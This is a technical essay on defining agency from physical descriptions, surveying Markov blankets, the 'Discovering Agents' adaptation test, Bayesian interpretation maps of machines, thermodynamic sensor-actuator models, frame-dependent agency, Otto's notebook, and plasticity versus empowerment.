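The algorithms that search for good policies all start from a tree in which someone has already marked the agent's decision points. A physical description has no such marks, so an account of agency in natural terms has to supply them. It should specify which parts of the world are agents and where each one ends, and explain why some of what an agent does counts as action while a stone's rolling downhill is only movement. Even Orseau and Ring's model, which treats the agent as a string that the world computes, requires someone to specify which string is the agent at the start.

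### Markov blankets

One proposal begins with the boundary. Let μ stand for the internal states of a system, η for the external states, and *b* for the states in between. The states *b* form a *Markov blanket* if

$$p(\eta, \mu \mid b) = p(\eta \mid b)\,p(\mu \mid b).$$

Anyone who knows *b* can then learn nothing more about the outside by examining the inside. Judea Pearl introduced the term for statistical models, where a variable's blanket contains all the other variables needed to predict it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston used it to explain where organisms end, as part of his *free energy principle*. According to this theory, a system that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring what they are like. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which respond to the outside, and active states, which respond to the inside. In a bacterium, the receptors on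 the membrane would be sensory states and the motors that turn its tail would be active states. Food in the water affects the chemistry inside only through the receptors.

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) describes how the theory derives beliefs from this boundary. The theory assumes that the organism and its surroundings together have a stationary distribution, meaning the probabilities of their joint states don't change over time. For each blanket state, it pairs the average internal state with the average external state. If different blanket states always have different internal averages, this pairing maps an internal average to an estimate of the external state. The bacterium's chemistry then represents a bell curve of possible surroundings, centred on that estimate.

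In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Friston's use of Markov blankets mistakes a modelling tool for a physical boundary. Pearl's blankets are part of a model and change when the modeller adds or drops a variable. Friston's are supposed to be the edges of things in the world, but the conditional independence that defines a blanket does not show that a thing has an edge there. This criticism seems right, because a blanket can also separate things that are not agents. In a row of falling dominoes, the middle one is a blanket between those before it and those after it, but neither group is an agent.

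A blanket may not even shield the inside from direct outside influence. Virgo and colleagues point this out for a version of the theory that defines blankets by the stationary distribution alone. Suppose the outside is a bit set by a new coin toss every second, the sensor is a second, unrelated coin toss, and the inside copies the outside's value from one second earlier. At any single moment the three bits are independent, so the sensor meets the definition of a blanket. Yet the outside completely determines the inside without acting through the sensor. Friston's earlier version rules this case out by restricting which states can influence which from moment to moment. This restriction gives a better boundary, but a stone's surface might satisfy it too.

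### Whether the system would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that exactly fits a pipe blocks the water completely, but it is not an agent because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

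Kenton and colleagues' main example is a mouse in the middle square of three. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The causal model has one variable for the mouse's choice, one for its final position and one for whether it gets the cheese. They give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes one mechanism, leaves it changed for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it, and checks whether the decision rule changes.

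| Chance of getting the cheese | original set-up | cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | mouse slips with probability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| go right | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| go left | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The mouse goes right at first and left after either change, so its decision rule depends on both mechanisms. The experimenter cuts some connections to find out why. If she makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese. If she makes its position independent of its choice, it stops responding to the cheese as well, so it made the choice for its effects. The procedure classifies the choice as a decision and getting the cheese as its goal.

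Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right decisions and goals under fairly strong assumptions. For example, every agent must optimise and learn of each intervention, and only decisions may respond in this way. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the real decisions but may also report decisions where there are none.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on how much of its history one includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before and fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat passes when considered together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained reinforcement-learning policies the same way, counting the training process as an agent but not the frozen policy it produces.

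The test also requires a memory somewhere. A mouse that forgot every trial could not adapt to new ice, even if it wanted the cheese. The absent-minded driver passes the test because he plans in the bar, before he starts driving. If getting home were worth 3 to him instead of 4, he would continue with probability 3/4 instead of 2/3. But if the payoffs changed after he left and nobody told him, he would keep his old policy, as the thermostat does.

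The number of agents the test finds depends on which variables the model includes. In one common design for learning machines, a critic scores each available act and an actor picks the act with the highest score. The critic's goal is for its scores to match the rewards that follow. The test finds two agents if the model includes all these variables, but if the scores are left out, it finds only one, which is trying to influence the reward. Both descriptions are accurate. However, a modeller who includes the scores but doesn't treat the actor as an agent will wrongly conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward.

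*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more damaging objection. A modeller can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the test finds an agent only in the version that has them. Kenton and colleagues do not define what makes a variable a mechanism, so the modeller could unknowingly determine the result. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also objects that nobody can apply the test in practice and that it assumes some variables represent utilities.

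### Reading a physical state as a belief

The adaptation test finds goals but says little about what an agent believes. Virgo and colleagues ask when one may read a system's physical state as a belief. Their *machine* has a set of states and a set of inputs, with a rule, possibly random, for how each input changes the state. To interpret it, an observer supplies a *model* φ, which gives the probability φ(*s* | *h*) of input *s* under each hypothesis *h* about the world, and an *interpretation map* ψ, which assigns each state *y* a probability ψ(*h* | *y*) for each hypothesis. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever input *s* can take the machine from *y* to *y*′,

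$$\psi(h \mid y)\,\varphi(s \mid h) \;=\; \Bigl[\sum_{h'} \psi(h' \mid y)\,\varphi(s \mid h')\Bigr]\,\psi(h \mid y').$$

This is Bayes' rule with the machine's next state in place of the posterior belief. (The formula covers a hidden fact that stays fixed, and Virgo and colleagues have a more general one for a hidden world that changes.)

One of their machines tracks the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can read it as judging whether a coin lands heads with probability 3/4 or 1/4. If the count is *k*, the belief in the first hypothesis must be 3ᵏ/(1 + 3ᵏ), which is 1/2 at zero, 3/4 after one head and 9/10 after two. The same counter also fits a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4, in which case the belief is 0.6 after one head and about 0.69 after two. Both readings obey Bayes' rule exactly, and nothing in the machine gives the observer a reason to prefer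 one over the other.

The interpretation depends only on how the machine works, not on where its inputs come from, so the machine's beliefs can be consistent but false. This is an advantage over Friston's theory, which derives beliefs from the machine's true surroundings. A machine moved to a strange environment keeps its old beliefs, as a person would.

However, consistency rules out useful interpretations of many fallible memories. If the counter has a maximum, a further head there leaves it in the same state, so its belief can't change, although Bayes' rule requires the belief to rise unless it is already certain. If the counter is certain at the maximum, it must stay certain on the way down, since neither outcome is impossible under either hypothesis. So the counter can't usefully be interpreted as having beliefs about the coin. The same holds for Hellman and Cover's five-state machine,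 although its error rate can be made arbitrarily close to the lowest possible for five states. Even the unlimited counter loses its useful interpretation if it has a tiny chance of resetting to zero, because consistency depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every input can take a finite machine from any state to any other, the only consistent interpretations give every state the same belief.

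Real memories are noisy, so by this standard few physical systems would count as having beliefs. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate inference. Until someone works these out, the theory describes ideal reasoners better than embedded ones. It does allow forgetting in one case. If a machine is certain of a hypothesis and then gets an input that the hypothesis rules out, Bayes' rule no longer applies, and the machine may move to any state, including one that represents complete ignorance.

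The main objection to interpretation maps is that someone has to choose one. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), a later work in the same programme, treats this choice as the observer's rather than the system's. The problem gets worse when actions are added. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) extends the maps to machines that act on partial information in pursuit of a goal, and notes that even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing a hidden world. Such "actions" exist only in the interpretation, so a method that finds them cannot by itself distinguish an agent from a machine with no outputs.

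### An agent built from thermodynamic parts

Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel (2021), in *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent*, tie sensing and acting more firmly to physics by using the flow of *free energy*, the energy a system has available to do work, to distinguish them. The world does work on a sensor, raising the sensor's free energy, while an actuator does work on the world, lowering the actuator's free energy. Between signals, a power source keeps both in a ready state away from thermal equilibrium, and both give off heat.

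The third part is a learning machine. It records each act, predicts the signal that will follow, compares the prediction with the actual signal and corrects itself. When its predictions are good enough, it contains a model of which acts lead to which signals. A mousetrap isn't an agent because it doesn't learn. It does have a sensor and an actuator by these criteria, since the mouse does work on the trigger and the spring does work on the mouse.

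Evans and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only actuator is a light source and whose only sensor is a light detector. It can learn only how its surroundings transmit and reflect light. Other agents with the same equipment would learn the same causal relations, within some margin of error. Sensing, acting and learning are irreversible, so an agent can act only towards the future and gain knowledge only of the past. All of these agents would therefore learn causes that run from past to future.

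A perfect learner would need an output with no entropy, which the third law of thermodynamics forbids, so a physical learner always has some chance of error. For a classical device, less noise also means slower learning. On this account, fallible learning is therefore part of being a physical agent, whereas the exact theory of interpretation maps does not allow for it.

The model's weakness is that it assumes its parts are already separate. Work done "on the sensor" crosses a boundary the theorist has drawn, and Evans and colleagues mention that in practice one machine may do all three jobs. Combining the model with Kenton and colleagues' test also introduces a circularity, because the test uses causal relations to find agents, while Evans and colleagues hold that which relations count as causal depends partly on an agent's perspective. This is harmless if one can describe work and free energy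 without taking any agent's perspective, but Evans and colleagues stay as neutral as they can about what these concepts mean.

### Agency relative to a reference frame

Each method so far has needed something that the physical description did not supply, such as a choice of variables, an interpretation map or a division into parts. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They take four properties of an agent, largely from a 2009 account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and claim that one can settle whether a system has each of them only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior commitments. (These are not Cartesian frames, which record an agent's options.)

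The first property is *individuality*, a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as an object in the world depending on what the person is doing with it. A similar choice arises for a learning program that passes its observations through a neural network. The agent can include the whole network or only the last few layers, and its best policy may differ between the two.

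The second is being the *source of its own action*. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does something in a thin sense, but the energy came from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird flaps its own wings. Abel and colleagues rely here on a test from Kenton and colleagues, who say that its result depends on which variables are chosen. One reasonable choice can reveal an agent when another does not.

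*Normativity* means having goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves perfectly if its goal is to do so, and a rock behaves perfectly if its goal is to roll downhill. Any behaviour is optimal for an agent that values every outcome equally. Some further principle must therefore separate meaningful goals from empty ones. The last property, *adaptivity*, also depends on a further choice, which is what has to change. A fixed rule that gives a different output for each input is adaptive if a change of output is enough, but not if the rule itself must change.

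Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument, without a proof or a formal definition of a reference frame. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying a choice is necessary.

A property can be relative to a frame and still be real. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both are facts, and a simple rule converts one speed into the other. The philosopher James Woodward, whom Evans and colleagues discuss, similarly says that what causes what is an objective matter once one has chosen the variables and the level of detail. Evans and colleagues add that agents with the same sensors and actuators tend to make the same choices. This explains why such agents agree, but agents with the same blind spot will also miss the same things.

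The four properties do not meet this standard equally well. Choosing boundaries and causal variables is somewhat like choosing whether to measure a train passenger's motion against the seat or the track. Once they are chosen, experiments can show whether changing a variable makes a difference. For goals and adaptivity, the frame includes the criterion for what counts as a meaningful goal or a real adaptation, and choosing that criterion comes close to choosing the answer. If everything about agency were like this, whether a thermostat is an agent would depend on the criterion chosen, just as whether a man is tall depends on the height that counts as tall.

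Kenton and colleagues' test reduces the problem because it checks for goals and adaptation together. Given the variables, there is a fact about whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and a rock would not. Predictive power is a weaker guide to agency. A 2018 proposal by Orseau and colleagues counts a system as an agent if citing an objective makes its behaviour shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues reply that when a system makes only a single yes-or-no choice, the description cannot be shortened, and that the rock in the pipe might qualify as an agent by accident.

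So agency can be relative and still real, but nobody has yet found a rule that converts verdicts about agency from one point of view to another, as there is for speeds. The actor-critic case is encouraging because the detailed and coarse descriptions both show a system that influences the reward on purpose. The objection about mechanism variables is discouraging, because if two ways of writing the same model contain the same information but give different verdicts, the verdict depends on notation rather than point of view.

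### Otto's notebook

For an agent with fallible memory, the location of the agent's boundary also determines what counts as forgetting. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes whatever he needs to remember. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so Otto already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked.

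Suppose the page with the address falls out of Otto's notebook. If the notebook is part of Otto, he has just forgotten the address. If Otto ends at his skin, he forgot it soon after writing it down, and losing the page is a change in his environment.

Otto's best plan is the same whether his notebook page counts as part of him or part of his environment. Suppose he has to choose between two streets, the page survives with probability 0.9, and without it he guesses. In both cases, he finds the museum with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. A decision tree does not record the boundary between Otto and his environment, because his information sets are the same whether the missing record was in his head or in his pocket. This is why Piccione and Rubinstein had to rule out notes as well as memories for their absent-minded driver.

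The boundary does affect which rules of belief apply. Suppose the page is still there, but with probability 0.1 someone has changed it to name the other street. The smaller Otto fell from certainty to 1/2 when he forgot the address. For him the page is evidence, which may be misleading, and reading it raises his belief in the street it names to 0.9 by ordinary conditioning. For the larger Otto the page is part of his memory, so an altered page would give him a false memory. His belief in the address he remembers falls from certainty to 0.9 once he allows for tampering, and conditioning cannot explain that drop.

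An agent with an unreliable memory ends up with the same belief as one that reads the same information from an equally unreliable external record. A theorist can therefore move the memory into the environment without changing the calculation, as long as the agent knows how reliable the record is and consults it as it would any other instrument. Orseau and Ring took this to its limit by letting the environment supply the agent's entire memory at every step. As more of the memory moves into the environment, less of what we would ordinarily call the agent remains inside the boundary.

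### Plasticity and empowerment

Once there is a boundary, one can measure what crosses it. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, return to the loop of acts *A* and observations *O* and use *directed information*. The flow from acts to observations over *n* steps is

$$I(A \to O) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i};\, O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term is the number of bits by which knowing the acts so far reduces one's uncertainty about the next observation, given the earlier observations. An agent's *empowerment* is the largest such flow it could achieve with the policies open to it, and its *plasticity* is the largest flow in the other direction that any of a set of environments could produce:

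$$\mathrm{Emp}(\Lambda, e) = \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} I(A \to O), \qquad \mathrm{Plas}(\lambda, \mathcal{E}) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} I(O \to A).$$

Here λ is an agent and *e* an environment. Abel and colleagues also generalise directed information to measure the influence of any stretch of acts on any stretch of observations, and the reverse. An agent has no plasticity if it always does the same thing or if its acts depend only on the time step.

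These definitions do not specify which side is the agent. Both sides respond to the history so far, and swapping acts and observations exchanges their roles. For any particular pair, the agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's power to influence Bob's bets equals Bob's susceptibility to her bets.

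The two quantities also limit each other. Suppose an agent and its environment exchange ten binary symbols each, with the agent going first. If the agent tosses a coin for each symbol and the environment echoes it, ten bits flow from agent to environment and none flow back. If the environment tosses the coins and the agent repeats each result a step later, nine bits flow to the agent and none flow from it. In general, the two flows add up to the information that the two sequences share, which cannot exceed ten bits here because each sequence has only ten binary symbols.

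Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a coin toss controls the light, so the mouse can learn from the light but cannot control it. The levers become more reliable toward the right, and in the rightmost room the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing from it. The limit applies only when learning and control are measured over the same two stretches of time, so an agent can take in information during one period and use it to control things in another.

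This resembles the result that nothing in a Cartesian frame is both observable and controllable. However, Garrabrant's result is an all-or-nothing claim about properties of the world, while the limit here is on a quantity of information and allows some of each. The symmetry between agent and environment is also exact here but only partial in a Cartesian frame. If an agent in a Cartesian frame observes a property that could go either way, its environment controls that property, but the converse can fail. When an agent chooses whether to take an umbrella without knowing whether it will rain, its environment controls the rain but the agent doesn't observe it. The definitions disagree most sharply about the bystander with a single option, who observes everything in Garrabrant's sense but has no plasticity because its acts never vary.

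In a deterministic environment, every agent's plasticity is zero, even if the agent reacts to everything it observes, because only one sequence of observations is possible given its actions. Abel and colleagues suggest that limited memory changes this from the agent's point of view. An agent that can remember only five observations has forgotten some of its past by the seventh step, so a deterministic environment may look random to it. A variant of plasticity that measured how observations influence the agent's memory, rather than its actions, would capture this effect. However, a smaller memory cannot increase empowerment, because it only reduces the set of policies the agent could follow.

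Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent exactly when it has some plasticity and some empowerment. These properties are symmetric between agent and environment, which counts against the proposal because the environment then qualifies whenever the agent does. A thermostat and a draughty room influence each other, so if one is an agent, so is the other. Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects separates the two only if one includes the thermostat's designers. They would have built a different thermostat if the heater cooled the room, whereas the room would go on losing heat as before even if the thermostat switched the heater off whenever the temperature fell.
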